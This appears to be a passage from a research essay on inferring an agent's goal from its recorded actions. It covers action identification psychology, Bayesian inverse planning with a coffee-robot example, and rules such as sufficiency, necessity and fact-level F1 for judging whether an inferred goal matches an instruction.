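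In 1986 Wegner, Vallacher and others reported the same pattern when the activity was taking part in a psychology experiment. Participants who had described the experiment by its details more readily accepted a suggestion about what taking part in it had meant. The effect therefore does not depend on one unusual cup, but a large modern replication would be stronger evidence than another small study from the same group.

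Wegner and colleagues found that students who endorsed one low-level description of college tended to endorse the others too (the ratings had a reliability of .80, where 1 is perfect). Ratings of high-level descriptions were much less consistent (.33). This makes sense if details belong to one account of the action while its higher meanings are alternatives to one another. Someone who thinks of college as a way to get a job need not also think of it as a way to become independent of their parents. Judges who move up from the details of a trajectory may likewise arrive at different high-level descriptions.

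### What observers do

All of these participants were describing their own actions. The evidence on people who watch others is thinner.

Kozak, Marsh and Wegner (2006) came closest to the question by having people choose between higher and lower descriptions of what another person was doing. In their first study, people who chose more higher descriptions also credited the other person with more of a mind, with a correlation of .30. FORRT's *What do i think you're doing?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Hin and Feldman repeated the study in 2021 and found a correlation of .08. The interval around the new figure runs from −.07 to .24 and the original one from .02 to .53, so a weak link remains possible, but there is little reason to count on it at present. If it exists, a judge who regards the robot as a mere machine might write "press the button" where another judge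 would write "make coffee".

Darren Newtson studied a different choice observers make, how finely to divide behavior into actions. In experiments from the early 1970s, he showed people films of someone doing a task and had them press a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. People could use small or large units on request, and they switched to smaller units after the person in the film did something unexpected. This resembles the third principle, except that the shift follows surprise rather than difficulty. But Newtson's units are stretches of time, so his results concern the extent of a description. An observer who marks the whole coffee errand as one unit could still describe the robot as making coffee or as looking after its user.

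*Construal level theory* more directly predicts that judges will describe an action at a higher level than the actor would. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them in time, in space or socially, or that are unlikely to happen. A judge is a different person from the actor, usually judges the action later and often does so from somewhere else. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, a review that connects the theory with action identification, explains that people usually lack the information they would need to picture distant things concretely and have only the information that suits an abstract picture, so over time they learn to think abstractly about whatever is distant.

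However, "more abstract" is as ambiguous as "higher". It could mean that distance leads a judge to name a further purpose or to drop details such as the colour of the mug, and the prediction would be hard to use without knowing which.

The effect is now in serious doubt. Most of the earlier studies were small, with a median of 48 participants, according to Keil's *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project* (2020), which sought laboratories to join a large replication. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a statistical critique on a blog, found no credible evidence for the effect in the published literature and predicted that the large replication would find none either.

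The CLIMR project closely repeated a 1998 study of distance in time and a 2006 study of distance in space, and added similar tests for social distance and likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask et al., 2026) reports the results, and a researcher who posts online as nicebread (2026) summarised the main figures. Among 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions, distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, with an effect of −0.27.

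Social distance is the kind that matters most for a judge, and the reversal turned out to come from the questionnaire, whose abstract and concrete answers also differed in how positive they sounded. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. Any measure of level that offers people ready-made descriptions could have the same problem, because "help the user" sounds both more positive and higher-level than "press the button".

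A separate team presented a broader audit at SIPS (2025), a conference on improving research methods in psychology. The team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of construal level, using samples two and a half times as large as the originals (6,513 people in all), and 19 failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory have replied that the multilab samples included many inattentive participants, and that other large, preregistered studies do find the effect. Inattention would shrink a real effect, but it is unlikely to have shrunk it this much. If inattentive participants show no effect, about nine in ten participants would have had to be inattentive to reduce the effect from 0.92 to 0.08. Distance may still slightly affect level, but we can't assume that a judge will describe an action at a higher level merely because someone else performed it.

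### What may carry over to a judge

A judge of a trajectory starts from low-level detail. In the experiments on emergence, people who were focused on details were more open to a higher-level meaning that someone else supplied. A judge who has only low-level detail may therefore readily accept whatever higher-level meaning the context suggests.

In the coffee errand, a nine o'clock call on the kitchen wall calendar might be enough for a judge to replace "make coffee" with "get the user ready for her call", which could well be right. But a judge who watched the same movements and saw a party invitation on that wall might just as readily write "prepare for guests". For a software agent, the suggestion could come from a page title, a file name or a stray remark in the judge's prompt.

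The instruction is the most prominent higher meaning available to a direct judge, so the hypothesis would help explain why such a judge might read the instruction into the actions. Hiding the instruction removes this suggested meaning but leaves all the others.

An experiment modelled on the college one could test this. Three groups of judges would watch the robot's errand. One group would list the steps, another would list the purposes the steps might serve, and a third would write nothing, to address the objection about commitment. Half of each group would then read that the robot was testing the machine, and the other half that it was serving a guest. If the hypothesis is right, the judges who listed steps should shift their judgments most towards the story they read. Running the same test on language models would show whether they share the tendency.

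Other parts of the theory transfer less well. The heavy cup worked on people who drank coffee every day and presumably had a familiar meaning for the action, which they lost sight of when the cup was awkward to use. A judge who has not seen the instruction has no such meaning to lose, and in that respect is more like a beginner. Wegner and colleagues expected an awkward cup to have little effect on beginners, who would already be thinking about details. They also expected beginners to accept a new meaning easily but soon lose it, because a beginner cannot perform the action with only its higher meaning in mind and has to return to the details.

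Failure makes people who are acting return to a lower-level description, but nothing similar corrects a judge. A cook who thinks only about the dinner party and forgets to boil the water will notice when the food isn't cooked. A judge who has described making coffee as "prepare for guests" does not have to make the coffee, so they can keep that description however badly it fits.

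## What a trajectory reveals about the level of its goal

In a small and well-understood setting, a judge can calculate how well a description fits a trajectory, usually by *Bayesian inverse planning*. This reverses planning, which works out the actions that would achieve a given goal. The judge starts with the actions and calculates, for each goal the agent might have had, how likely an agent with that goal would have been to act this way. If the robot walks past the tea and fills the coffee machine, the judge should become more confident that the robot wants coffee, because an agent that wants coffee would probably have done the same and an agent that wants tea would not.

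The same recording of an agent's actions can contain good evidence for choosing between two levels of description of its goal and no evidence for choosing between two others.

### From actions back to a goal

Write $g$ for a candidate goal and $\tau$ for the trajectory. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid \tau) = \frac{P(g)\,P(\tau \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,P(\tau \mid g')}, \qquad P(\tau \mid g) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g).$$

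$P(g)$ is the *prior*, the probability the judge gives the goal before seeing the agent act. $P(\tau \mid g)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would produce this trajectory. $P(g \mid \tau)$ is the *posterior*, the goal's probability once the judge has seen the trajectory. The sum runs over all candidate goals $g'$ and makes the posteriors add up to 1. In the second formula, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there, and $T$ is the number of actions. This formula uses $\propto$ ("proportional to") because it leaves out how the world responds to each action, which doesn't depend on the goal and so cancels.

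The judge still needs a rule for how an agent with a given goal behaves. Most models assume that it is approximately rational, so it usually takes the cheaper route but sometimes doesn't:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}.$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $g$ from state $s$ when the first action is $a$, and the sum runs over every action $a'$ available in $s$. $\beta$ sets how strongly cost guides the agent. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks actions at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always picks the lowest-cost action.

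This rule treats every bad move as a slip, but an agent may also make a bad move because it planned badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models an agent that searches for a plan only up to a limit, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without noticing that it needs two other keys, and gets stuck. An observer who assumed that agents always choose achievable routes would struggle to explain this, but the paper's method still identifies the blue gem as the goal. A judge can therefore conclude that the robot was trying to make coffee even if it never made any.

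### The size principle

General goals allow more outcomes than specific ones, and this affects their likelihoods. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied the same problem in people learning what words mean. A child hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could mean Dalmatian, dog, mammal or animal. Max is an example of all four, so the child can't find the right meaning by elimination. Xu and Tenenbaum propose that learners instead judge how probable each meaning is.

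The score depends on the *size principle*. Suppose that a hypothesis $h$ allows $|h|$ different outcomes, all equally likely. The probability of seeing $n$ particular outcomes, each of which fits the hypothesis, is then

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}.$$

A narrow hypothesis gives each of its outcomes a higher probability, so it receives more support when one of them occurs. Its advantage grows with each example that fits it. If a new word meant "animal", it would be a strange coincidence for the first three examples all to be Dalmatians. Shah and colleagues applied this principle in 2018 to inferring a task's specification from demonstrations.

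Take a kitchen with four mugs and three hot drinks, which allows 12 combinations of drink and mug. The judge considers three goals:

- "Coffee in the blue mug" allows one outcome and has a prior of 0.1.
- "Coffee in any mug" allows four outcomes and has a prior of 0.6.
- "Any hot drink in any mug" allows all 12 outcomes and has a prior of 0.3.

The robot makes coffee in the blue mug. The likelihoods are 1, 1/4 and 1/12, and multiplying each by its prior gives 0.1, 0.15 and 0.025. Dividing these by their sum, 0.275, gives posteriors of about 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09. The narrowest goal is now more than three times as probable as before, although "coffee in any mug" is still the most probable.

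| What the judge has seen | Coffee in the blue mug | Coffee in any mug | Any hot drink in any mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Coffee in the blue mug | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Coffee in the blue mug, twice | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Coffee in the blue mug, then in the white mug | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each run with the blue mug multiplies the odds of "coffee in the blue mug" against "coffee in any mug" by four. A third such run would raise the probability of the blue-mug goal to 0.91. A single run with the white mug would rule that goal out if the robot never made mistakes. If a robot that wants the blue mug picks up one of the other three mugs in 5% of runs, the blue-mug goal would still have a probability of about 0.04.

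The 0.55 for "coffee in any mug" is the probability that the robot wanted coffee and had no preference about the mug. A robot that wants coffee in the blue mug also wants coffee, so the probability that it wanted coffee at all is 0.36 + 0.55, or 0.91. It certainly wanted a hot drink, because all three goals include that. A judge who wants to avoid saying anything false will therefore favour general descriptions, because stating the exact aim risks getting the details wrong.

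The answer also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a second judge knows that this household is particular about its mugs and starts with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After one run with the blue mug, this judge gives "coffee in the blue mug" a probability of 0.80. The two judges would write down different goals even though they saw the same recording and applied the same rule. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss a proposal that young children have a built-in prior of this sort and expect a new noun to name a category of medium breadth, such as "dog", though researchers disagree about whether they do. If people have a similar preference among goals, it might lead them to infer "make coffee".

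Hiding the instruction removes what would normally be the judge's best source for a prior, but it also removes the temptation to mistake trying to follow the instruction for following it. Suppose the user asked for the white mug, and the judge initially gives a 95% probability to the robot aiming for that mug and 5% to it aiming for coffee in any mug. The robot then takes the blue mug. If a robot aiming for one mug picks up a particular wrong one in 1 run out of 60, then by the same arithmetic the judge should still give a probability of 0.56 that the robot was aiming for the white mug and slipped. That is a reasonable inference about the robot's aim, but the robot still failed to do what the user asked.

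People may not apply the size principle to repeated runs as readily as the formula suggests. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that when people learned a new word from several examples of a narrow category, they interpreted it narrowly only if they saw all the examples at once. Raising the number of examples from three to six made no difference. A person who watches the robot's runs one after another might therefore miss that the mug was always blue, and could be more likely to notice it with the recordings side by side.

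### When the blue mug is simply the nearest

The size principle assumes that the agent is equally likely to produce any outcome that fulfils its goal. But a real agent has reasons to prefer some of these outcomes. An efficient robot will take the blue mug if it is the nearest, whether or not its goal specifies the colour.

In the example, a perfectly efficient robot with the goal "coffee in any mug" now takes the blue mug with probability 1. A robot with the goal "any hot drink" also takes the blue mug, but it makes coffee only a third of the time. The likelihoods for "coffee in the blue mug", "coffee in any mug" and "any hot drink" become 1, 1 and 1/3, and the posteriors become 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The rise of "coffee in the blue mug" from 0.1 to 0.125 comes entirely from the choice of drink. The choice of mug doesn't help the judge distinguish between the two coffee goals, and "coffee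 in any mug" is still six times as probable as "coffee in the blue mug", as it was before the robot moved.

Repeating the run in the same kitchen can't raise the probability of "coffee in the blue mug" above one in seven, however often the robot takes the nearest mug. This is a problem for anyone who trains an agent on many attempts from the same starting arrangement, because a hundred recordings may contain no more evidence about the colour than one.

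Less efficient agents fall between the two cases. Suppose the blue mug is one step closer than each of the other three, and each step adds 1 to the cost. With $\beta = 1$, a robot that wants coffee in any mug takes the blue one with probability $1/(1 + 3e^{-1})$, or about 0.48. The probability is about 0.87 with $\beta = 3$ and 1/4 with $\beta = 0$, as in the original example. So a judge has to know how efficient the robot is to decide how much its choice of mug reveals about its goal.

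The evidence for a specific goal is strongest when the agent goes farther than a more general goal would require. If the blue mug is two steps farther away than the others and $\beta = 1$, a robot whose goal is coffee in any mug would choose the blue one only about 4% of the time. If a robot whose goal is coffee in the blue mug would fetch that mug from any distance, one run to it gives "coffee in the blue mug" a posterior of 0.77, higher than after two runs with all the mugs equally near.

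Efficiency also limits how strongly the size principle favors a specific goal over a vague one like "help the user". In the earlier log of 1,000 errands, 950 helped the user and 40 produced coffee. If the robot picked at random among the errands that fulfilled its goal, any particular coffee errand would be about 24 times as likely under "make coffee" as under "help the user". But a robot trying to help would pick whatever helps most at the moment, and at ten to nine, with a call coming up, that may well be coffee. The coffee errand can then be just as likely under "help the user" as under "make coffee".

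### Why means and ends need a hierarchical model

The three goals in the mug example are alternatives, but a robot can have all the goals in a means-end chain at once, such as "grasp the blue mug", "make coffee" and "bring the user a coffee". If a judge treats these as alternatives too, their probabilities have to add up to 1, so at most one can exceed a half. Adding "press the button" to the list would then lower the probability of "make coffee", though the judge has learned nothing new about the robot.

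A *hierarchical model* avoids this by giving the agent a final goal and a series of subgoals on the way to it. At any moment the agent acts efficiently towards its current subgoal, and when it reaches that subgoal it turns to the next. For subgoals $g_1, \ldots, g_M$, the last of them being the final goal, the likelihood is

$$P(\tau \mid g_1, \ldots, g_M) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \; \prod_{t \in I_m} P(a_t \mid s_t, g_m),$$

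where $I_m$ is the set of steps during which the agent is pursuing $g_m$. If the trajectory doesn't reach all the subgoals in order, the likelihood is zero. The judge can now ask about each link separately, and "the plan included grasping the mug" and "the plan included making coffee" can both have a probability close to 1.

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) tested whether people reason like this. Its 29 participants watched workers in a simulated warehouse collect numbered items and carry them to a destination. Nine items stood in three rows, and a worker could take at most one from each row. Every job had one or two lists of required items, which the participants couldn't see. Workers could also pick up extra items, but only if they added no steps to the route. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and had to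 work out how many lists there were and what was on them.

A worker in the warehouse may carry an extra item to the destination without needing it, just as someone may take the blue mug because it happens to be nearest. In one job, the workers kept leaving the shortest route to fetch item 5, and the participants and the model concluded that item 5 was required. In another job, every path was an efficient way to reach the destination, so no single path gave direct evidence of a required item. But all eight paths passed item 1 or item 3, which would be unlikely if the workers had only been heading for the destination. The participants and the model correctly inferred two lists, one with item 1 and the other with item 3.

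The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.973 with the proportion of people who chose each list. The alternatives did much worse, in ways that are useful for thinking about judges:

- A model that interpreted each path separately reached 0.644. It used the same rule for efficient action, but it couldn't notice patterns across the eight paths.
- A model that put on the list every item a worker had passed reached 0.495. This resembles a judge who includes every visible detail in the inferred goal.
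- A model that scored a list by how many paths contained it reached 0.267. It treated an item that a worker passed by chance like an item that a worker made a detour to fetch.

Nakahashi and colleagues then used the inferred lists to direct a simulated helper, which fetched an item the worker still needed. After seeing only a few earlier paths, the helper did almost as well as one that knew the true lists. The researchers call their scenarios extremely simplistic compared with real behaviour, and this simplicity probably helped both the people and the model. The workers' possible subgoals were nine numbered squares, so nobody had to decide how to describe them.

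### Habits that look like goals

A detour is good evidence of a subgoal only if the agent would otherwise have taken the shortest route. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people often choose among routines that have worked before instead of looking for the shortest route. Someone crossing a city may consider walking or taking a taxi but never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. If they take the taxi, an observer who expects efficient behaviour might mistake the means for an end and conclude that they like sitting in taxis.

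Cundy and Filan built a model in which the agent chooses among such routines as well as single actions, and the observer sees only the actions. They tested it first on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. Some squares carried no penalty for entering, perhaps because they had little traffic, and the observer had to infer which ones from five trips. The driver used familiar routines that were good but not optimal, such as reaching a landmark by way of the driver's workplace. Even when the routines were not specified in advance, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.55, while the standard method gave it less than 0.03. However, the simulated driver was built to plan the way the model assumes, which gave the model a large advantage.

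The test on real people is more informative. In the online game Wikispeedia, players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking links. Players often head for a broad article like "United States" or "Europe" first because it links to many others. An observer who assumed that each click followed the shortest path to the target would misread some of these moves. Given the clicks so far, the model had to distinguish the player's true target from a random article equally far from the current page. Adding about 150 familiar articles as possible intermediate destinations raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

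The gain of four percentage points is modest, though Cundy and Filan call it a large boost. Their method did no better than one earlier researchers had used, which compared the text of the articles, and a more elaborate method from those same researchers outperformed both. The result does show that allowing for routines helps with real behaviour, in a game where the final goal is known for certain.

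The two studies disagree about what a subgoal is. In the warehouse, the task requires the worker to collect item 5, whereas the taxi driver passes the workplace only out of habit and would reach the passenger's destination just as well by another road. Both look like detours on a recording. A household robot might cross the kitchen for the blue mug because its user wants that mug, or because its training examples happened to contain a blue one. The figure of 0.77 for the distant mug rests on the assumption that the robot had no such habit, and a judge who thinks a habit is plausible should put less weight on the detour.

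### Goals that nobody has listed in advance

All of these calculations start with a list of possible goals. A judge who writes an inferred goal in words has no such list, and has to think of "coffee in the blue mug" before giving it any probability. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people use the subgoals an agent has already achieved to think of complete goals that include them, and then discard the goals that would make the agent's actions irrational. If a friend boils a kettle, for example, an observer quickly thinks of tea, but discards that goal if the friend pours the water down a blocked drain.

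In the experiment, 100 people each watched eight of 16 scenarios in which someone stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, and typed in as many guesses as they liked. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. A stack reading "ink" suggests "pink". But if the next move puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would not cover a letter they needed.

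Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared people's guesses with those of three models, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Their own model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept. A model that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that only completed the visible letters, regardless of whether the moves made sense, scored 0.30–0.32. These differences are small, and all three models fall well short of the 0.44 overlap between two groups of people. Clearer evidence that people consider whether a move would be rational comes from scenarios like the "pink" one, where they did considerably better than the model that only completed letters.

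Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the overlap measure because a correlation can make two sets of guesses look alike when they merely share many zeros. In the warehouse, each job had 63 possible lists, with up to one item from each of three rows, and people and the model would both have put most of them near zero. The correlation of 0.973 therefore probably overstates how closely the model tracks people's reasoning, though the rival models were scored the same way and still did far worse.

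In some scenarios, the first moves suggested one word but turned out to be a way of reaching letters for another. People held on to the misleading guesses longer than the model did when it tracked many guesses, and the model matched people best when it tracked only two. If judges of longer recordings also consider only a couple of goals at a time, they may mistake an early step for the goal itself. For example, a robot that starts by emptying the dishwasher could seem to be tidying up when its goal was only to get a clean mug.

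### Observations that separate levels

A trajectory contains evidence about the level of an agent's goal when the agent would have behaved differently under one description of that goal than under another. Three observations are especially useful: what the agent does when its surroundings change, what it does when a method fails, and where it stops.

If the judge can have the robot repeat the errand, the judge should move the mugs between runs. The blue mug is probably part of the robot's goal if the robot fetches it wherever it is placed, but probably not if the robot always takes the nearest mug. The change also has to disrupt any habit. A robot that routinely fetches blue mugs will do so from any shelf, so moving the mug would not expose the routine, though offering the user's favourite drink in a different kind of cup might. Repeated runs help only if the goal stays the same, which is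 a safer assumption for an agent that receives the same instruction each time than for a person on different mornings.

If the blue mug is dirty, the robot may wash it or take a white one, and its choice is evidence of whether the colour mattered. Its response to a broken coffee machine is evidence about the rest of the goal. If it makes instant coffee instead, using the machine was only a means. If it makes tea, the goal was probably a hot drink. A single failure like this can reveal more than many smooth runs, and it may occur within one recording, so the judge need not run the robot again. Errors and backtracking are therefore some of the most valuable parts of a trajectory. In the Wikispeedia study, however, Cundy and Filan excluded games in which players used the back button, to keep the calculation manageable.

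*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), a study of partial trajectories, shows why a judge may miss such a switch. It simulates pedestrians who walk between 24 places. Each walker first chooses a type of activity, such as getting food, and then one of the four places that offer it, leaving out any that it believes are closed. The activity is a more general goal than the place. A walker who believes its usual café is closed will go somewhere else for food, and an observer who noticed the reason could infer that the goal was food and not that café.

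The observer in this study was a neural network that saw some of the walker's earlier trips and part of the current one. It identified the exact destination in 36% of cases after half the path and 56% after the whole path. A Bayesian inverse planner, which was given a good model of how the walkers move, scored 35% halfway and 93% at the end. So even a well-informed observer usually can't name the place halfway through, though it might be able to name the activity. The network had more trouble detecting when a walker believed a place was closed. Its F1 score for this, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was only 33% out of a possible 100%. A judge who doesn't know that the walker thought the café was closed sees only a walk to a different restaurant, and can't tell whether the walker changed goals or just found another way to reach the same goal.

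Where an agent stops is evidence of the level of its goal. If the robot's final goal had been to grasp the blue mug, it would have stopped with the mug in its hand. If it leaves the full mug under the coffee machine, its goal was probably to make coffee. If it carries the mug to the desk, its goal probably included bringing the coffee there. This evidence helps rule out descriptions that are too low-level, but a robot can also stop because it ran out of time or power, or because it is waiting for the user to speak.

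Stopping is much weaker evidence about how far up the chain of purposes the goal lies. One means can serve several ends, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with an imaginary game show. The gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, the bronze one is behind a red door, and each door needs a key of its own colour. A player who picks up the red key is probably after the bronze trophy, but one who picks up a yellow key could be after gold or silver. The player will at least have to walk to one of the trophies, and that will show which one they want. The robot that delivers the coffee may have nothing left to do, whether its goal was to bring the user a coffee or to get her ready for her nine o'clock call, so its stopping may not show which goal it had.

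The judge can tell those two goals apart only on a morning when they lead to different actions. If the user's call moves to eleven, a robot whose only goal is to bring her a coffee will bring it at the usual time, while a robot whose goal is to have her ready for the call has a reason to wait.

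## When an inferred goal counts as matching the instruction

Once the judge has written down a goal, a comparison rule is needed to determine whether it is close enough to the instruction, since the two will rarely be identical. For example, if a user asked for coffee in the white mug, the judge might write "make coffee" or "make coffee in the blue mug", and the rule must specify whether each counts as a match.

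Three yes-or-no rules follow from satisfaction, the relation that holds when every reasonable way of fulfilling one task also fulfils another:

- The *match rule* accepts if the inferred goal and the instruction satisfy each other.
- The *sufficiency rule* accepts if the inferred goal satisfies the instruction, so that doing what the goal says is enough to carry out the instruction.
- The *necessity rule* accepts if the instruction satisfies the inferred goal, so that anyone who carries out the instruction has to do what the goal says.

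A *graded score* instead measures how much content the two descriptions share and returns a number.

Berkovitch and colleagues call it a *match* when satisfaction holds in both directions and a *partial match* when it holds in only one. They assumed their recordings were successful, so a partial match meant only that a description was too vague or too detailed. Which direction holds matters much more when the agent may have failed.

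### What the yes-or-no rules get wrong

Write $I$ for the instruction, $G$ for the inferred goal and, as before, $F_E(G)$ for the reasonable trajectories that fulfil $G$. If the robot's trajectory $\tau$ is one of these, and $G$ satisfies $I$, then

$$\tau \in F_E(G) \subseteq F_E(I),$$

so the robot also fulfilled the instruction. The sufficiency rule therefore never accepts an attempt that broke the instruction, provided that the attempt fulfilled the inferred goal. The price is that it rejects good work that the judge describes too generally. If the robot uses the white mug as asked and the judge writes "make coffee", the rule rejects the attempt, because someone can make coffee without the white mug.

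The necessity rule lacks this protection. Here $F_E(I)$ lies inside $F_E(G)$, so the trajectory can fall inside $F_E(G)$ but outside $F_E(I)$. If the robot used the blue mug instead of the white one and the judge writes "make coffee", the rule accepts that goal, because every way of making coffee in the white mug is a way of making coffee. It would accept "help the user" for almost any instruction. If the user had asked only for coffee, the rule would reject "make coffee in the blue mug", even though the robot did what was asked, because the request didn't require a blue mug.

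The match rule accepts only when both of the other rules do. It protects against false acceptance as the sufficiency rule does, but it rejects good work if the judge's description is too vague or too detailed. *World-aware Planning Narratives Enhance Large Vision-Language Model Planner* (2025) uses such a rule to check rewritten instructions for household robots. A model judges whether two instructions describe the same task goal, following a prompt to consider objects and actions but not methods. The white mug could count as an object or as part of the method, and a "no" alone wouldn't show which instruction required more.

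The necessity rule is useful while an attempt is under way. Making coffee in the white mug requires picking it up, so "pick up the white mug" passes the rule and is a sign of progress, though not a sign that the robot has finished.

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) applies the sufficiency rule in a system called InferAct, which steps in when an agent is about to do something hard to undo, such as clicking "Buy Now". A model infers the task from the agent's actions and observations. InferAct then uses a second prompt to check whether completing that task would also complete the user's task, and alerts the user if it would not. Fang and colleagues chose this one-way test because a user who asked for a vanity bench gets what they wanted if the agent buys a grey one with metal legs. If the test fails but the action might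 come midway through a task, InferAct uses another prompt to check whether the agent is on the right track.

In one example from the InferAct paper, a user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent selected custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the error, while the other methods in the comparison did not. The sufficiency rule suits this kind of error because even a vague inferred goal, "buy blackout shades", would have failed it.

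InferAct had the best macro-F1 in eight of the nine combinations of three task types and three language models. (Macro-F1 averages how well a method catches errors and how well it accepts correct work.) On web shopping with Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, the version that answers only true or false scored 0.59, against 0.29 for asking the model directly whether the agent was correct. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because InferAct's second prompt also includes the agent's actions. Some false alarms were unrelated to the level of the inferred goal. When the task was to heat an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo flagged that the apple might need slicing first. A judge that adds requirements to the instruction will reject correct work even under the sufficiency rule.

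The rule also ignores anything the agent does beyond the instruction. "Make coffee and order a new coffee machine" satisfies "make coffee", so a robot that did both would pass. The match rule would reject the unwanted purchase, but it would also reject the harmless blue mug for the same reason.

### Counting shared facts

The best-developed graded score for inferred goals is BiFact, which Caduri, Efros and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Fact*, built for recordings of people using websites and phones. It works in three steps:

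1. A language model splits the reference description, here the instruction, into facts too small to divide further. "Book a flight to Paris for a weekend business trip" becomes four: book a flight, the destination is Paris, the trip is for business, and it lasts a weekend.
2. The model splits the inferred goal in the same way, using the first list as a guide so that the two lists line up.
3. The model checks whether each fact in one description follows from the other description as a whole, and then does the same in the opposite direction.

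*Precision* is the share of the inferred goal's facts that follow from the instruction. *Recall* is the share of the instruction's facts that follow from the inferred goal. F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{\text{facts in } G \text{ that } I \text{ implies}}{\text{facts in } G}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{facts in } I \text{ that } G \text{ implies}}{\text{facts in } I}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

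If recall is 1, everything the instruction asks for follows from the inferred goal, so the sufficiency rule is met. If precision is 1, the necessity rule is met. F1 is 1 only when both are 1, so an F1 of 1 corresponds to a match. Below 1, swapping the values of precision and recall leaves F1 unchanged.

### Two errands with the same score

Suppose the user asks for coffee, in the white mug, brought to the desk. The robot uses the blue mug, and the judge writes "make coffee and bring it to the desk". Both facts in the inferred goal follow from the instruction, so precision is 1. Two of the instruction's three facts follow from the inferred goal, so recall is 2/3, and F1 is

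$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.8.$$

On another day the user asks only for coffee brought to the desk. The robot does the same thing as before, but this time the judge writes "make coffee in the blue mug and bring it to the desk". Precision is 2/3, because the user never mentioned a blue mug, and recall is 1. F1 is again 0.8, although the robot broke the instruction on the first day and did everything the user asked on the second.

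The table lists these two errands with seven others. In every row the robot makes coffee in the blue mug and brings it to the desk, so all the inferred goals accurately describe what it did.

| Instruction | Did the robot fulfil it? | Inferred goal | Match rule | Sufficiency rule | Necessity rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | yes | coffee | accept | accept | accept | 1 |
| Coffee | yes | coffee, to the desk | reject | accept | reject | 0.67 |
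| Coffee | yes | coffee, blue mug, to the desk | reject | accept | reject | 0.5 |
| Coffee, to the desk | yes | coffee | reject | reject | accept | 0.67 |
| Coffee, to the desk | yes | coffee, to the desk | accept | accept | accept | 1 |
| Coffee, to the desk | yes | coffee, blue mug, to the desk | reject | accept | reject | 0.8 |
| Coffee, white mug, to the desk | no | coffee | reject | reject | accept | 0.5 |
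| Coffee, white mug, to the desk | no | coffee, to the desk | reject | reject | accept | 0.8 |
| Coffee, white mug, to the desk | no | coffee, blue mug, to the desk | reject | reject | reject | 0.67 |

The robot followed the instruction in six rows. The sufficiency rule accepts five of these, the necessity rule three and the match rule two. Of the three rows with the wrong mug, the necessity rule accepts two and the others accept none. The sufficiency rule does best here, though it would do worse with a judge who usually writes vague goals.

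No F1 threshold separates good attempts from bad ones. One of the wrong-mug errands passes at a threshold of 0.8, and only exact matches pass at any higher threshold.

In the last three rows, F1 is also higher when the judge leaves out the robot's mistake. The robot scores 0.67 if the judge mentions the blue mug and 0.8 if the judge doesn't. A single omission lowers F1 less when the instruction is longer. If an instruction contains ten facts and the inferred goal leaves out only the one that the robot got wrong, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.95.

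One remedy is to give recall more weight. With a common variant of the score that treats recall as twice as important,

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

the errand that broke the instruction scores 0.71 and the one that fulfilled it scores 0.91. Another remedy is to weight individual facts. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026), which describes a contest on recommendation systems, scores descriptions of items by weighting each point of information by importance and counting missing and additional content separately. For the coffee robot, a missing mug colour could then cost more than an unrequested one, but someone would have to set the weights.

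Neither the sufficiency rule nor the necessity rule can recover a detail that the judge left out. If the judge writes "make coffee and bring it to the desk" both for a robot that used the white mug and for one that used the blue, any rule that compares only the instruction and the inferred goal has to give both robots the same verdict. The sufficiency rule rejects both, and the necessity rule accepts both. Telling them apart requires a more detailed inferred goal or another look at the trajectory.

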